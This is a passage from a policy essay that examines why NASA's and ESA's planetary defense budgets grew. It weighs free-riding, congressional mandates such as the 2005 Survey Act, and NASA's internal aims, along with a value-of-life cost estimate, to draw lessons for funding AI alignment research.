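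Two international groups coordinate this work. The UN General Assembly endorsed both in 2013, the year of the Chelyabinsk explosion. The International Asteroid Warning Network, which NASA coordinates, brings together observatories and issues warnings. ESA chairs the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group, in which space agencies discuss how to respond to a threat. Neither group can order a launch or make a government pay for anything. Barrett's table lists deciding which countries should pay as a reason to cooperate on single-best-effort goods, but these groups leave that decision to each government.

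### Free-riding, sharing or prestige

Until 2019, other countries appear to have been free-riding. The United States ran the search, other countries used the results, and Europe declined to pay for a spacecraft for a test that NASA was going to carry out anyway. Most countries still contribute little or nothing, as one would expect when adding a small sum would gain them little.

Hera fits this view less well. If governments treat each other's spending as a substitute for their own, Europe should have spent less as the United States spent more. Instead, ESA approved its most expensive planetary defense mission when NASA was already building DART. Hera's job is to measure the effects of DART's collision, so the American spending made the European spending more useful. *The ESA Hera Mission* (Michel, Küppers and colleagues, 2026) describes Hera as Europe's contribution to a joint test with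 DART.

This is cost-sharing of a sort, although no treaty divided the cost. Each side built its own spacecraft and spent most of the money on its own companies and scientists. ESA's rules also require it to distribute contracts among member countries roughly in proportion to what they pay in. A government that votes for Hera therefore gets industrial work as well as safety, so it is hard to tell how much it would have paid for safety alone. The United States is also free-riding a little, since it will use Hera's measurements without having paid for the mission.

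Prestige probably played a part too. ESA calls Hera "Europe's flagship Planetary Defender", which suggests the mission was meant to do more than fill a gap in NASA's data. National pride is an even more plausible explanation for a Chinese test, since China could read the published results from DART and Hera. But the test would not merely repeat those missions, because another asteroid might not respond as Dimorphos did.

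A country might also want its own spacecraft because it does not trust another country to use one. A push too weak to make an asteroid miss Earth would move the impact elsewhere, perhaps to another country. Some asteroids might be too large, or discovered too late, to stop with anything except a nuclear explosion, and Green finds in *Planetary Defense* that governments have become more interested in that option. Safety from asteroids may be a public good, but control over the spacecraft is not, so China can free-ride on an American telescope much more comfortably than on an American decision about where to push an asteroid.

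Green also reports an unprecedented rise in political will around the world after Chelyabinsk. That could explain why several governments became active in the same decade, even if none was responding to American spending. But that political will was not enough to save AIM three years later, so alarm alone does not explain the European record.

Self-interest explains well why the United States paid for planetary defense when other countries did not, but it explains little about the timing. According to 2003 estimates, searching for smaller asteroids was already worth far more to the United States than it would cost. NASA was still spending $3.3 million a year on asteroids in 2008. That rose about twelvefold to $40.5 million by 2014, although neither the danger nor the number of Americans it threatened had grown that much.

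## The view that laws and alarming events produced the money

Politicians' attention to the danger from asteroids changed between 1990 and 2014, although the danger itself hardly did. The usual account uses this change in attention to explain when funding grew. An asteroid passes close to the Earth or explodes over a city, lawmakers order NASA to act, and the budget grows. The NASA Office of Inspector General's *Assessing NASA’s Strategy to Protect Earth from Hazardous Asteroids and Comets* gives this account, stating that by 2014 the agency had "rapidly scaled up" its search in response to the Survey Act.

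The record looks good for this view at first sight.

| Alarming event | Official response | Legal form | NASA's asteroid budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1989: near pass by a large asteroid | 1990: order to study detection and deflection | House committee report | Not known |
| 1994: comet hits Jupiter | 1994: order to plan a survey of 1 km objects | House committee direction | Still about $1 million in 1995 |
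| None, though *Deep Impact* was in theaters | 1998: goal of finding 90 percent of 1 km objects | NASA commitment | Doubled to $3 million |
| 2004: Apophis | 2005: Survey Act | Statute | About $4 million, then $3.3 million in 2008 |
| 2013: Chelyabinsk | 2016: planetary defense office | NASA decision | $20.4 million in 2012, $40.5 million in 2014 |
| None | 2022: NASA authorization | Statute | About $150 million in 2022, $296.7 million in 2024 |

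### The requests of the 1990s were not laws

In March 1989 an asteroid about 500 meters wide passed some 690,000 kilometers from Earth, less than twice the distance to the Moon. Astronomers discovered it only after its closest approach. The following year the House science committee directed NASA to study how to find such objects faster and how to deflect or destroy them.

The House Committee on Science and Technology's *Near-Earth Objects* (2007), a hearing briefing, attributes this order to NASA's 1990 authorization act. But the law Congress passed that October, the *National Aeronautics and Space Administration Authorization Act, Fiscal Year 1991* (1990), contains no instruction about dangerous asteroids. The order came from the House committee's report on a separate bill. The committee filed that report on September 26, 1990, according to GovInfo's *Space Sciences*, an index of congressional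 proceedings. Committee reports explain bills to other lawmakers and often include instructions to agencies. These are not legally binding, but agencies usually follow them because the committee that wrote them oversees their work.

NASA carried out the studies, but little else happened. In July 1994 fragments of Comet Shoemaker-Levy 9 struck Jupiter and left dark clouds about as large as the Earth. That month the committee gave NASA ten years to catalog, "to the extent practicable", every comet and asteroid wider than a kilometer whose orbit crosses the Earth's. NASA described the directive as an amendment to its authorization bill, while the committee later said it came from the report on the bill. The bill never became law, so the directive was not a statute in either case. NASA's *U.S. Congressional Hearings and Statements* (2008) lists both of the committee's early orders as "statements".

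NASA asked a group under Eugene Shoemaker, one of the comet's discoverers, to plan the survey. *The Near-Earth Objects Survey Workgroup Report*, by Shoemaker, Boyarchuk and colleagues, found that NASA was spending about $1 million a year on searches. At that rate, astronomers would not find 90 percent of the one-kilometer objects until the middle of the twenty-first century. The group recommended spending $24 million over five years.

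Reports from the time suggest that NASA set the goal of the 90 percent survey itself, though some accounts say Congress ordered the survey in 1998. SpacePolicyOnline's *Planetary Decadal Embraces Planetary Defense, Endorses NEO Surveyor* says Congress directed NASA to do it, and Popular Science's *It's not sci-fi* calls it a legal requirement. The Christian Science Monitor's *If Asteroids Drop In, Will We See Them Coming?*, from the time, called it "the agency's goal". At a House hearing in May 1998, Representative Rohrabacher scolded NASA for spending less than Shoemaker's group had recommended. Carl Pilcher of NASA answered that the agency was committed to finding 90 percent within a decade. He explained that NASA had put the goal in its strategic plan, found the funding for it inadequate and doubled that funding to $3 million, according to the agency's memo of the hearing by Cherry (1998),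 in *Asteroid impact study finds effects of collisions or explosions on small asteroids*.

Some of the best evidence for the view comes from a NASA official who, under questioning, explained a funding increase by citing a goal that had grown out of a congressional request, which followed a spectacular event. But the increase took four years and was tiny. At the same hearing, the astronomer Clark Chapman complained that little had come of either study (Chapman, 1998, *The Threat of Impact by Near-Earth Asteroids*). Even so, NASA's asteroid budget over the next decade came close to what Shoemaker's group had wanted and was enough for the one-kilometer survey.

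### Apophis and the Survey Act

NASA did not want to take the next step, which was to look for smaller objects. In October 2002 its science chief, Edward Weiler, told a House hearing that such a survey would be premature. He added that if astronomers did it from the ground, NASA should have no part in it, because NASA was primarily an agency for space missions. Congress overruled this position three years later, so lawmakers were now leading the agency, at least on paper.

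Apophis, the asteroid that many accounts credit for the Survey Act, cannot have inspired the bill but may have helped it to pass. Rohrabacher introduced the first version on June 9, 2004, ten days before anyone discovered the asteroid. Astronomers briefly gave Apophis a nearly 3 percent chance of hitting the Earth in 2029, but not until that December. The bill did not pass that year, and Rohrabacher introduced it again in March 2005. The House Committee on Science's *George E. Brown, Jr. Near-Earth Object Survey Act* (2005), the committee's report on the second version, mentions "recent press accounts of asteroids passing close to the Earth".

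Earlier near passes might have prompted asteroid laws. The House Science Committee's *The Threat of Near-Earth Asteroids* (2002) describes three in the first half of 2002, including an asteroid that astronomers noticed four days after it had passed. When alarms are this common, almost any asteroid law will closely follow one, so the timing is weaker evidence than it seems that alarms cause laws.

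The same few lawmakers were also involved throughout. George Brown, the California Democrat for whom the Act is named, chaired the House committee when it made its 1994 request. NASA remembered him as the survey's strongest supporter in Congress. Rohrabacher led the 1998 hearing and sponsored the Act. Near passes gave them opportunities to act, but other members of Congress who read the same headlines wrote no bills.

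### What the Act achieved without money

Congress passed the Survey Act in December 2005 as part of a NASA authorization bill. Unlike the requests of the 1990s, it was a statute. It amended the 1958 law that founded NASA, adding the detection and tracking of NEOs to the agency's purposes to give the country warning of an impact. After that, NASA officials could no longer argue, as Weiler had, that the job might belong to someone else.

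The Act also set the 90 percent target and its 15-year deadline. It required NASA to send Congress a recommended survey method and a proposed budget within a year, and an account of what it had done and spent in the fifth year (U.S. Code, *George E. Brown, Jr. Near-Earth Object Survey*).

People outside NASA have used that number ever since. Rusty Schweickart, a former astronaut who campaigned for asteroid defense with the B612 Foundation, quoted it to Congress in 2007, in testimony that SpaceRef published. In 2014 NASA's auditors measured the program against it and found one full-time employee in charge of a search that was far behind schedule. The auditors say their report gave NASA officials the justification they needed to set up the Planetary Defense Coordination Office in January 2016. In 2020 they cited the unmet goal again when they urged NASA to seek money for NEO Surveyor.

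The deadline remained useful after NASA missed it. For fiscal 2022, the House and Senate appropriations committees both demanded a report on NASA's progress toward the 2005 goal. When NASA proposed delaying NEO Surveyor that year, Republicans on the House science committee used the Act's own verbs to complain that the agency had "failed to plan, develop, and implement a program" to meet it. None of this guaranteed money, but officials who neglected the search had to explain themselves to members of Congress who could cite the law.

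### Chelyabinsk and the 2022 authorization

The 2013 explosion over Chelyabinsk was the most alarming of these events because it injured people. SpacePolicyOnline credits it with "galvanized interest" in the asteroid threat, and it may have made the 2014 budget increase easier to defend, but NASA had probably planned much of that increase beforehand. The White House sent Congress its 2014 request in April 2013, about eight weeks after the explosion, and agencies begin drafting their requests many months ahead. The budget doubled between 2012 and 2014, but it had already jumped to $20.4 million in 2012, before the explosion.

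As of April 2026, Congress had last passed a NASA authorization in 2022, according to the Congressional Research Service's *NASA Appropriations and Authorizations* (2026). That law requires NASA to maintain the planetary defense office, which the agency had created six years earlier, but it authorized sums for NASA only through fiscal 2023. The planetary defense budget more than doubled in 2024, the first year without an authorized sum. Congress evidently did not need a current authorization to fund the program, just as it had not felt obliged to fund the search after passing the Survey Act.

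### Public support

Alarming events might affect budgets through voters, who do favor monitoring asteroids. In 2023 the Pew Research Center asked Americans how high a priority NASA should give to various tasks, and "monitor asteroids, other objects that could hit Earth" came first. Sixty percent called it a top priority, 30 percent called it important but a lower priority, and 9 percent said it was not too important or that NASA should not do it. The top-priority share was 64 percent among Democrats and 57 percent among Republicans.

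Popular Science's headline about the survey referred to support for asteroid defense *spending*, but Pew's question did not mention money. People who want NASA to watch for asteroids might not want to pay for a $1 billion telescope, or might assume that NASA already has one. The question also covered only monitoring, not deflection.

Public opinion is a poor guide to NASA's budget. Sending astronauts to the Moon and Mars came last in the same survey, yet returning them to the Moon is costing tens of billions of dollars. Pew also got similar answers about asteroids in 2018, just before the planetary defense budget rose sharply, so a change in opinion does not explain the increase. Broad support that differs little by party probably makes planetary defense harder to cut, which would help explain why the White House spared it in 2025 while trying to halve the rest of NASA science.

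### The five years after 2005

The biggest problem for this view is that the budget stayed near $4 million a year for about five years after the Survey Act, the strongest law in the sequence.

In March 2007, NASA sent Congress the report that the Act required. The Act had demanded a recommended option and a budget, but the report contained no recommendation and no cost estimate. NASA planned to keep spending $4.1 million a year through 2012, with $3 million of it going to search teams and telescopes. It wrote that it "cannot initiate a new program at this time" because of budget constraints.

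The survey's cost was too small to have been the constraint. The team planning what is now the Vera C. Rubin Observatory in Chile estimated that the telescope could complete the survey in 12 years for about $125 million. That is roughly $10 million a year, or 0.06 percent of NASA's budget at the time. The telescope did not yet have final approval, so NASA could not have bought the survey in 2007, but it could have asked for money to prepare. The House committee held a hearing that November to ask why NASA had not complied. Congress could have provided the money without waiting for NASA to request it, but it did not.

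A defender of the view can reply that mandates work slowly. The first large budget request came in early 2010, and when the money arrived, NASA spent much of it looking for the objects Congress had told it to find. The 140-meter goal later became the basis for NEO Surveyor. Without that goal, NASA might have stopped searching after finding the one-kilometer asteroids, which Weiler's testimony suggests it would have preferred.

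This argument explains what the money bought better than it explains when the money came. The Act doesn't explain why NASA asked for more in 2010 and not in 2007, when it had just told Congress what the options were. The three-year delay makes other explanations plausible, such as Dreier's view that the money came when asteroid work served NASA's other aims. The 1998 increase shows that pressure from Congress could get NASA to spend a few million dollars, but there is no comparable evidence that it produced the tens of millions that came later.

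### A goal before a budget

This view implies that a legal goal for alignment research is worth having even before there is money to meet it. A legislature gives up little by passing one, and the goal can stay in law after attention to an alarming event fades. Rohrabacher's bill was already written when Apophis frightened people. Supporters of alignment research could likewise have a bill ready before an AI system causes a serious accident.

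Much would depend on whether lawmakers could find a measurable target for alignment. The 90 percent figure was so useful to auditors and advocates because anyone could check NASA's progress against it. Legislators who pass a law without funding it may also feel they have dealt with the problem. Supporters would still have to fight for an appropriation, and the asteroid searchers waited more than five years for theirs.

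## The view that the money came when asteroid work served NASA's other aims

In early 2010 NASA requested more than five times as much money for its asteroid search as it had the year before. Dreier argues that the reason was NASA's new plan to send astronauts to an asteroid. The danger had not changed, and the Survey Act was already four years old. On this view, asteroid work gets money when it serves the existing aims of a bigger program.

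### Dreier's study

In the 2019 study, Dreier observes that the case for searching for asteroids was as good in 2005 as in 2019, so it cannot explain why the budget grew about fortyfold in between. Dreier therefore looked for things that did change. The study lists what the President requested and what NASA received in each year from 2008, and compares the jumps with the dates of laws, asteroid scares and changes in NASA's plans. It also draws on the written justifications NASA sent to Congress with its requests. In 2023 Dreier extended the study to cover later budgets.

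Dreier reached six conclusions. Alarming events lead to new policies, but a supportive policy does not guarantee money. Funding grew because NASA requested it, and NASA requested more when asteroid work helped its other programs. Planetary defense did badly when it had to compete with science missions. A lot also depended on a few determined people, including Lindley Johnson, who argued for asteroid defense as an Air Force officer in the 1990s and later ran NASA's program for just over two decades.

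*How Planetary Defense Grew More Than 4000% in 15 Years*, the Planetary Society's slides for Dreier's 2023 talk, puts this view more briefly: "External events drive policy" and "Internal events drive funding". It adds that growth came "mostly" at NASA's request.

The table below uses Dreier's figures for the years when the budget jumped. The last column lists other possible causes.

| Fiscal year | Requested | Received | Aim it served, according to Dreier | Other possible causes |
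|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | $20.8 million | $7.8 million | Sending astronauts to an asteroid | National Research Council study, bigger NASA budget |
| 2012 | $20.4 million | $20.4 million | The same | The same |
| 2014 | $40.5 million | $40.5 million | Asteroid Redirect Mission | The unmet 2005 goal |
| 2017 | $50 million | $60 million | Work for a Maryland laboratory | A good chance to test deflection in 2022 |
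| 2018 | $50 million | $76 million | The same | The same |
| 2019 | $150 million | $157 million | The same | The same, plus a separate budget line |

### Astronauts on an asteroid

In 2009 the Obama administration appointed a panel to review Constellation, NASA's program to return astronauts to the Moon. The panel called the program "unsustainable" and suggested a "flexible path" that could include a visit to a near-Earth asteroid. A few months later, in its fiscal 2011 budget request, the White House proposed canceling Constellation and raising funding for the asteroid search from $3.8 million to $20.8 million. NASA told Congress that the search would look for objects "which may be destinations and resources for our exploration of the solar system". Later in 2010 the administration directed NASA to send people to an asteroid by 2025.

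In The Planetary Society's interview *We're entering a new era of planetary defense* (2021), Dreier suggested to Johnson that NASA's interest in sending people to an asteroid had helped the program gain resources. "Well, that's true," Johnson answered, adding that it had made more people at NASA aware that some asteroids come within reach of astronauts. Johnson ran the program, so his agreement is useful support for this explanation, but he was responding to a suggestion and went on to talk about awareness rather than money.

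NASA had to wait until 2012 for the increase. Congress never passed the 2011 spending bill, according to the American Institute of Physics, and a continuing resolution held most programs near their previous level. Dreier's table shows $7.8 million for the asteroid search in 2011. The NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA's Efforts to Identify Near-Earth Objects and Mitigate Hazards* (2014) puts that year's budget at about $20 million, but the lower figure is more plausible. *NASA FY2012 Budget and NEO Program* (2011), a blog post written midway through fiscal 2011, projected about the same funding as in 2010, $5.8 million. The White House asked for $20 million again for 2012, and NASA got it.

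NASA's plans for the money make the astronaut explanation less convincing. *Update on NASA FY2011 budget and NEO funding* (2010) quotes the agency's science directorate, which said the extra $16 million a year would speed up the search for objects less than a kilometer wide. NASA meant to analyze asteroid data from its WISE space telescope, collect more from Pan-STARRS, and support the planetary radars at Arecibo in Puerto Rico and Goldstone in California. It also planned to study ways to find objects of 140 meters or less, and to determine what it would need to know about an asteroid to deflect it. A planetary defense program would want all of this work, and none of it was specifically for astronauts.

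The list also resembles the advice in the National Research Council's *Defending Planet Earth*, published in early 2010. According to the inspector general's summary, the council found that NASA lacked the resources to meet the 2005 goal and urged support for observations at Arecibo and Goldstone. Dreier acknowledges that the report contributed to the increase and that NASA cited it in the request.

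The timing of the reports does little to show which explanation is right. The council's final report probably came too late to shape a request that NASA would have drafted in 2009, but the council had already warned in its interim report that August that the survey had no funding of its own. The panel on human spaceflight also reported in 2009. Congress had requested the council's study, so if the study influenced NASA, lawmakers deserve some of the credit that Dreier gives to the astronauts.

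The 2011 request also proposed more money for NASA as a whole, and an extra $16 million for asteroid work is easier to find in a growing budget, whatever the reason for the increase.

### The plan to move an asteroid

The next jump came in the request for fiscal 2014, when NASA proposed the Asteroid Redirect Mission. A robotic spacecraft would capture a small asteroid and move it into orbit around the Moon, where astronauts could visit it. NASA first had to find a suitable asteroid. It proposed doubling the search budget to $40.5 million and told Congress that the resulting information "will support the proposed mission to retrieve an asteroid". Dreier, too, thinks the Chelyabinsk explosion came too late to have caused the increase.

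However, NASA gave more than one reason for the increase. *Finding Near Earth Objects Before They Find Us!*, a NASA slide presentation, quotes another passage from the 2014 request, which says the doubling "reflects the serious approach NASA is taking to understand the risks of asteroid impacts". The passage mentions only afterward that the search would "also help identify potential targets" for astronauts. *NEO Program update*, a presentation for the asteroid warning network IAWN, quotes an official statement that the growth since 2009 showed the administration placed a "high priority" on protecting the planet.

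A budget justification is meant to persuade, so officials had good reason to mention every benefit that might appeal to someone. The passages Dreier quotes show that NASA thought the astronaut plan would help win support for the search, but not that NASA would have asked for less money without that plan.

Much of what NASA bought with the new money would have made sense for either the redirect mission or the Survey Act. It paid for larger cameras, better data systems and more telescope time, which help to find faint asteroids of any size. The auditors described these purchases as efforts to meet the 2005 goal. NASA's choice of asteroids might have revealed more about its motives, because the two purposes called for very different sizes. The redirect mission needed an object of up to 1,000 tons, which, if it were ordinary rock, would be less than 10 meters across and would probably break up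 harmlessly in the atmosphere. The Survey Act is concerned with objects at least 14 times as wide.

The collapse of the astronaut plan is a better test. SpacePolicyOnline's *House Appropriators Reject Asteroid Redirect Mission, Want Astronauts on Moon* reported that in May 2016 the House Appropriations Committee recommended no money for missions to asteroids under the redirect plan. In March 2017 the Trump administration announced that it would cancel the mission, according to *NASA Receives More Than $19.6 Billion in 2017 Omnibus Spending Bill*. If funding for the asteroid search had depended on the astronaut mission, it should have fallen.

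Excluding DART, the program's funding did fall briefly, from $43.9 million in 2017 to $35 million in 2018, a drop of a fifth. It rose to $59 million in 2019, the most the program had ever received, although NASA no longer planned to send anyone to an asteroid. The drop may have had nothing to do with the end of that plan, since DART was taking a growing share of the planetary defense budget at the time. By 2019, funding for the search no longer depended on a crewed mission, even if it had in 2010.

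### DART and the Maryland laboratory

The two increases that Dreier connects with astronauts added about $37 million a year, only about a quarter of the growth between 2008 and 2019. Most of the rest went to DART, which received $98 million in 2019.

The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory in Maryland managed DART for NASA, with support from several NASA centers (Rivkin, Cheng and colleagues, 2024). In 2017 the laboratory was finishing the Parker Solar Probe, a spacecraft that studies the Sun, and was not due to manage another planetary mission. Without one, it would have had trouble keeping its engineers busy. Dreier suggests this explains why Congress suddenly took an interest in deflecting asteroids.

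Congress gave NASA $10 million more for planetary defense than the White House had requested in 2017, and $26 million more in 2018. DART received $16.1 million and $41 million in those years, although NASA did not formally propose the mission until its 2019 budget request. By early 2017 the DART team had completed its first phase of work. The project manager, Cheryl Reed, said the next phase would not begin until Congress had settled NASA's budgets for 2017 and 2018, according to *Future of Asteroid Intercept Mission Depends on Congress*.

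This is hard to reconcile with the conclusion that the growth came from NASA. The agency did ask for $150 million in 2019, by far the largest jump in the series, but by then Congress had been adding money for two years. NASA was asking for money to finish a mission that lawmakers had helped start. Dreier qualifies the conclusion with "mostly" in the slides, which allows for exceptions, but DART accounts for too much of the growth to be a minor one.

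DART is better evidence for Dreier's broader claim that asteroid work gets money when it solves somebody's immediate problem, in this case that of a laboratory and the politicians who represented it. The Survey Act doesn't explain the extra money well, since crashing a spacecraft into a known asteroid does nothing to find unknown ones. But Dreier infers the lawmakers' motive from the laboratory's location and lack of other work, and says only that their interest "likely stemmed" from these.

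Johnson had other explanations for DART's approval. Didymos would pass close enough to the Earth in the fall of 2022 for telescopes on the ground to measure the result. No other known pair of asteroids would provide a similar opportunity before Didymos returned in the 2060s. The mission was also cheap, at about $330 million, and the European Space Agency wanted to take part. Any of these reasons could have persuaded NASA or Congress even if the laboratory had been fully occupied.

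Johnson also stressed the importance of a separate budget line. Planetary defense had been a small part of a research account, but after NASA created the Planetary Defense Coordination Office, Johnson could submit a request for the program and make the case for a spacecraft. NASA made planetary defense a major program line in fiscal 2018.

NASA established its Planetary Defense Coordination Office in January 2016, according to the NASA Office of Inspector General, not in 2019 as Dreier's 2023 paper says. This matters to the argument because the office already existed when Congress began adding money for DART. Officials justified creating the office with an audit that had measured the program against the Survey Act, so the law may have helped DART indirectly by giving the program enough standing to ask for a spacecraft. *A History of Near-Earth Objects Research* (Conway, Yeomans and Rosenburg,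 2022) connects NASA's new responsibility in 2016 with Chelyabinsk and growing public concern. If so, an alarming event also contributed to the funding several years later.

### Applied work in a science agency

Planetary defense might need outside support because it fits poorly in NASA's planetary science division, which runs it. The division mainly studies the solar system. The asteroid search produces knowledge too, but its main purpose is to warn people. The NASA Office of Inspector General calls this applied science and found that being applied science had put the program at a disadvantage in competing for missions, research and money. Scientists have long ranked NASA's planetary missions in a survey published every ten years, but they did not endorse planetary defense in it until 2022, according to SpacePolicyOnline.

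Johnson told Dreier that nobody in planetary science in 2021 would have denied that asteroid defense was part of NASA's job, but that 15 years earlier people definitely would have.

Staffing suggests that the program's position is still weak. In 2013 one official at NASA headquarters was responsible for 64 grants, contracts and other awards worth $20.5 million. By May 2025 the budget was roughly 15 times as large, but the planetary defense office still had only one full-time civil servant, helped by a contractor and several part-time staff.

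In July 2023 NASA's policy and strategy office drafted a study which found that the planetary defense program had too few staff and had lost out to high-profile projects such as the Perseverance Mars rover. NASA never released the study because officials expected objections from the science directorate and the agency's leaders. In September 2023 the planetary defense office proposed changes that included two new posts and a higher rank for its head. Science managers discussed the proposal in March 2024 but had not acted on it by January 2025. One official told the auditors that the division supported the higher rank but that other positions had to be dealt with first.

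This is good evidence that planetary defense has found it hard to win support within NASA on its own merits. It helps explain why the program would benefit from serving NASA's other aims, but it does not show that doing so produced any particular increase. The auditors themselves described the growth before 2014 as a response to the Survey Act. The staffing figures also suggest that serving a larger program did little for the office itself, which stayed almost as small as before while the money paid for telescopes and spacecraft.

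### Too few cases to isolate a cause

Dreier's explanation rests on three or four budget increases at one agency. NASA's plans for astronauts changed several times in those years, so an increase had a fair chance of coming soon after one of the changes.

The explanation is also very flexible, because NASA has so many aims that almost any increase would have served at least one of them. Dreier counts human spaceflight, technology development and jobs among the aims that asteroid work might serve. To test the idea, someone would have to identify the useful allies in advance and then see whether money followed. Comparing asteroid work with other small NASA programs that had no such allies in 2010 would also help. If their budgets rose just as fast, the plan to visit an asteroid would matter much less as an explanation.

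Internal budget papers from 2009 and 2012 might show who proposed the increases and what the White House said about them. The closest evidence in Dreier's work is Johnson's interview, which supports more than one view. Johnson agreed that the astronauts had helped, but also said that "there's nothing like having video evidence" of an impact to convince people who help decide budgets but don't know the subject well.

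Even so, Dreier's account explains the timing better than the Survey Act does alone. It gives a reason for NASA to ask for more money in 2010 and not in 2007, and the program's former head accepts part of it. The council's study could also explain the date, and both may have contributed. An official who already wanted to expand the search could have used the study to show what was needed and the astronaut plan to persuade colleagues who had never cared about asteroids. Weiler, the science chief, had told Congress in 2002 that a search for smaller objects was premature. In May 2010 he presented the proposed increase at a workshop on NASA's exploration plans, according to *NASA presentation on new space plans* (2010).

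### Offering a solution to somebody else's problem

Dreier advises supporters of planetary defense to present it as a tool that helps an agency reach its near-term goals, not as one more problem for the agency to solve. The reason, according to the Planetary Society's *The Space Advocate Newsletter, April 2023* (2023), is that "saving humanity wasn't enough". Dreier hopes that the same approach can work with other countries' space agencies. But money won this way may disappear when the agency's interests change. Dreier's example is NEO Surveyor, which lost funding in 2022 and 2023 after NASA's plans for astronauts had shifted to the Moon.

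Supporters of alignment research could follow this advice by finding a government agency that already needs reliable AI systems. That would be easier than asking the agency to care about a catastrophe that may never happen. It would not require a new law or a frightening accident, and a program that starts small inside an agency can build a staff and a track record.

But an ally has its own priorities. In 2014 NASA's auditors found that managers of the asteroid program could not explain how some of the projects they supported advanced the program's goals. The auditors' examples of outside work included the Asteroid Redirect Mission. An agency that paid for alignment research might likewise want help with the systems it was already using, and have little interest in the more powerful ones that worry many alignment researchers. Some of the work would serve both purposes, as better telescope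 cameras did. Supporters would need to identify the research that served only their own purpose and find another way to pay for it.

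## The view that the record shows how little governments will pay

NASA's asteroid budget has grown enormously from a few million dollars a year, but it is still small relative to the number of lives at stake. In *Existential AI risk*, the economist Judith Chevalier (2025) estimated how many American lives the spending saves on average and found that the government had paid about $750,000 for each, a tenth of her benchmark for the value of a life. On this view, asteroid defense shows how little even a rich government will pay to prevent a catastrophe, and supporters of alignment research should expect no better.

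Chevalier made the calculation in a comment on a paper by another economist, Charles Jones. The paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), argues that the United States should probably spend at least 1 percent of its income every year on reducing the risk that AI causes human extinction.

### Putting a value on a life

Both economists use the value of a statistical life (VSL). In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley explain where government agencies get the number. Researchers ask people what they would pay for a small reduction, often 1 in 10,000, in their risk of dying, or they observe what shoppers pay for smoke alarms and bike helmets and how much extra employers pay to fill dangerous jobs.

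Suppose 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying this year. Together they would pay $10 million, and on average one fewer of them would die, so the value of a statistical life (VSL) is $10 million. The VSL is based on what people would pay to avoid a small risk, not the price they would put on their own certain death. The US Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million, within a range of about $7 million to $16.5 million.

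Jones starts from $10 million, the value for a 40-year-old with about 40 years left to live. If the catastrophe comes in ten years, that person will lose only 30 years, so Jones reduces the value to $7.5 million. Chevalier uses the same figure.

### Jones's model

In Jones's model, a typical person divides income between consumption and reducing a one-time risk of extinction that comes after about ten years. Spending on safety reduces consumption now but improves the chance of being alive later. The person should keep spending on safety until the last dollar spent on it is worth no more than the last dollar spent on consumption.

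At that point, the share of income spent on safety, divided by the share left for consumption, is the product of three numbers. The first is the effectiveness of spending, which Jones initially sets very low, at 0.01, meaning that spending 1 percent more reduces the risk by 0.01 percent of its current level. The second is the risk itself, which Jones sets at 1 percent. The third is the value of a person's remaining life, about 180 times what an American consumes in a year. Multiplying 0.01 by 1 percent by 180 gives 1.8 percent.

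Jones then solves the full model under more detailed assumptions, including that spending can remove at most half of the 1 percent risk and that spending a whole year's GDP would remove a quarter of the risk. The best policy is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years, which would lower the risk to 0.67 percent. Because nobody knows the right inputs, Jones also ran the model 10 million times with inputs drawn at random. The best amount averaged 8.1 percent of GDP. In about a third of the runs it was zero, because the risk was too small or too hard to reduce. These results don't count the welfare of future generations.

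Gilson (2026) notes in an article for Stanford's business school that even 1 percent of GDP is more than $310 billion a year. Jones argues that such sums are realistic because the United States gave up about 4 percent of GDP to limit Covid-19, which killed about 0.3 percent of people.

Chevalier doubts that this shows what a country would pay to prevent extinction. People who stayed home during the pandemic mainly protected themselves, and a government that paid for a vaccine could give it to its own citizens first, but a country that prevents extinction protects everyone. Jones mentions asteroids only in passing, as another risk the model could cover. Chevalier saw that they allow a better test, because governments have spent money on defending against them.

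### Chevalier's calculation

Jones used the value of a life to work out what a government should spend, while Chevalier used what the government spent to work out how much it seemed to value a life.

An impact that might bring down civilization happens about once in 700,000 years, and Chevalier assumes it would kill everyone in the United States. An impact that could destroy a city happens about once in 20,000 years. The United States covers 2 percent of the Earth's surface, so an impact of this kind should hit the country about once in a million years. Together, these give a yearly risk of 2.4 in a million.

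Chevalier guesses that NASA's work has permanently halved this risk. If so, it lowers the risk to each of 340 million Americans by 12 in a million over ten years, which would save about 4,100 lives. The government spent $3 billion, or roughly $750,000 per life saved. That is about $9 per American for a reduction in risk worth $90 at the $7.5 million benchmark.

The $3 billion is deliberately high. NASA has spent only about $2 billion on planetary defense since 1998, which would lower the figure to about $500,000. Chevalier also finds that Europe underspends to a similar degree.

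The calculation assumes that every dollar buys the same amount of safety, and Chevalier acknowledges that the implied value would be higher if later dollars buy less. Later dollars do buy less in Jones's model, because each equal sum removes the same fraction of the remaining removable risk. If $3 billion halves the asteroid risk, a second $3 billion would halve it again. The first halving would be worth about $31 billion to Americans, the second $15 billion, the third $8 billion, the fourth $4 billion and the fifth $2 billion. The fifth would be worth less than its $3 billion cost, so on these assumptions the government should have spent about $12 billion, four times Chevalier's figure.

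### How many people would die

The most obvious problem is that Chevalier counts a city-destroying strike as if it killed all 340 million Americans. Nugent and colleagues cite simulations in which asteroids 180 to 200 meters wide have a small chance of affecting a million people, and only if they hit a crowded region. If every such strike on the United States killed a million people, halving the risk would save about five lives in ten years. Leaving these strikes out raises the cost of saving a life to about $1.2 million.

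The larger impact might not kill everyone either. *How cost-effective are efforts to detect near-Earth-objects?* (Newberry 2021) uses a 1992 NASA estimate that an object between 1 and 10 kilometers wide could kill a quarter of the world's people. If it killed a quarter of Americans, the same money would have saved about 600 of them, at $5 million each. That is two-thirds of the benchmark, so the spending hardly shows that the government puts a low value on life.

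However, Chevalier also makes protection look too expensive by leaving out every benefit after the first ten years. A known orbit lets astronomers rule out an impact for about a century. Economists give later benefits less weight, and at a discount rate of 3 percent a year, a century of equal yearly benefits is worth about 32 times one year's benefit today. Counting the later benefits would cut the estimated cost per life saved by about two-thirds.

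The table shows how much the answer depends on these choices. The first row is Chevalier's estimate, and every row uses the same $3 billion.

| Assumptions | American lives saved | Cost of each |
|---|---|---|
| Chevalier's own | 4,100 | $0.75 million |
| No deaths from city-destroying strikes | 2,400 | $1.2 million |
| The same, and larger impacts kill a quarter of Americans | 600 | $5 million |
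| The same, with benefits lasting a century | 1,900 | $1.6 million |
| Larger impacts kill everyone, but the money gets credit only for 1 km objects found since 2011 | At most 240 | At least $12 million |

### The cheap search did most of the work

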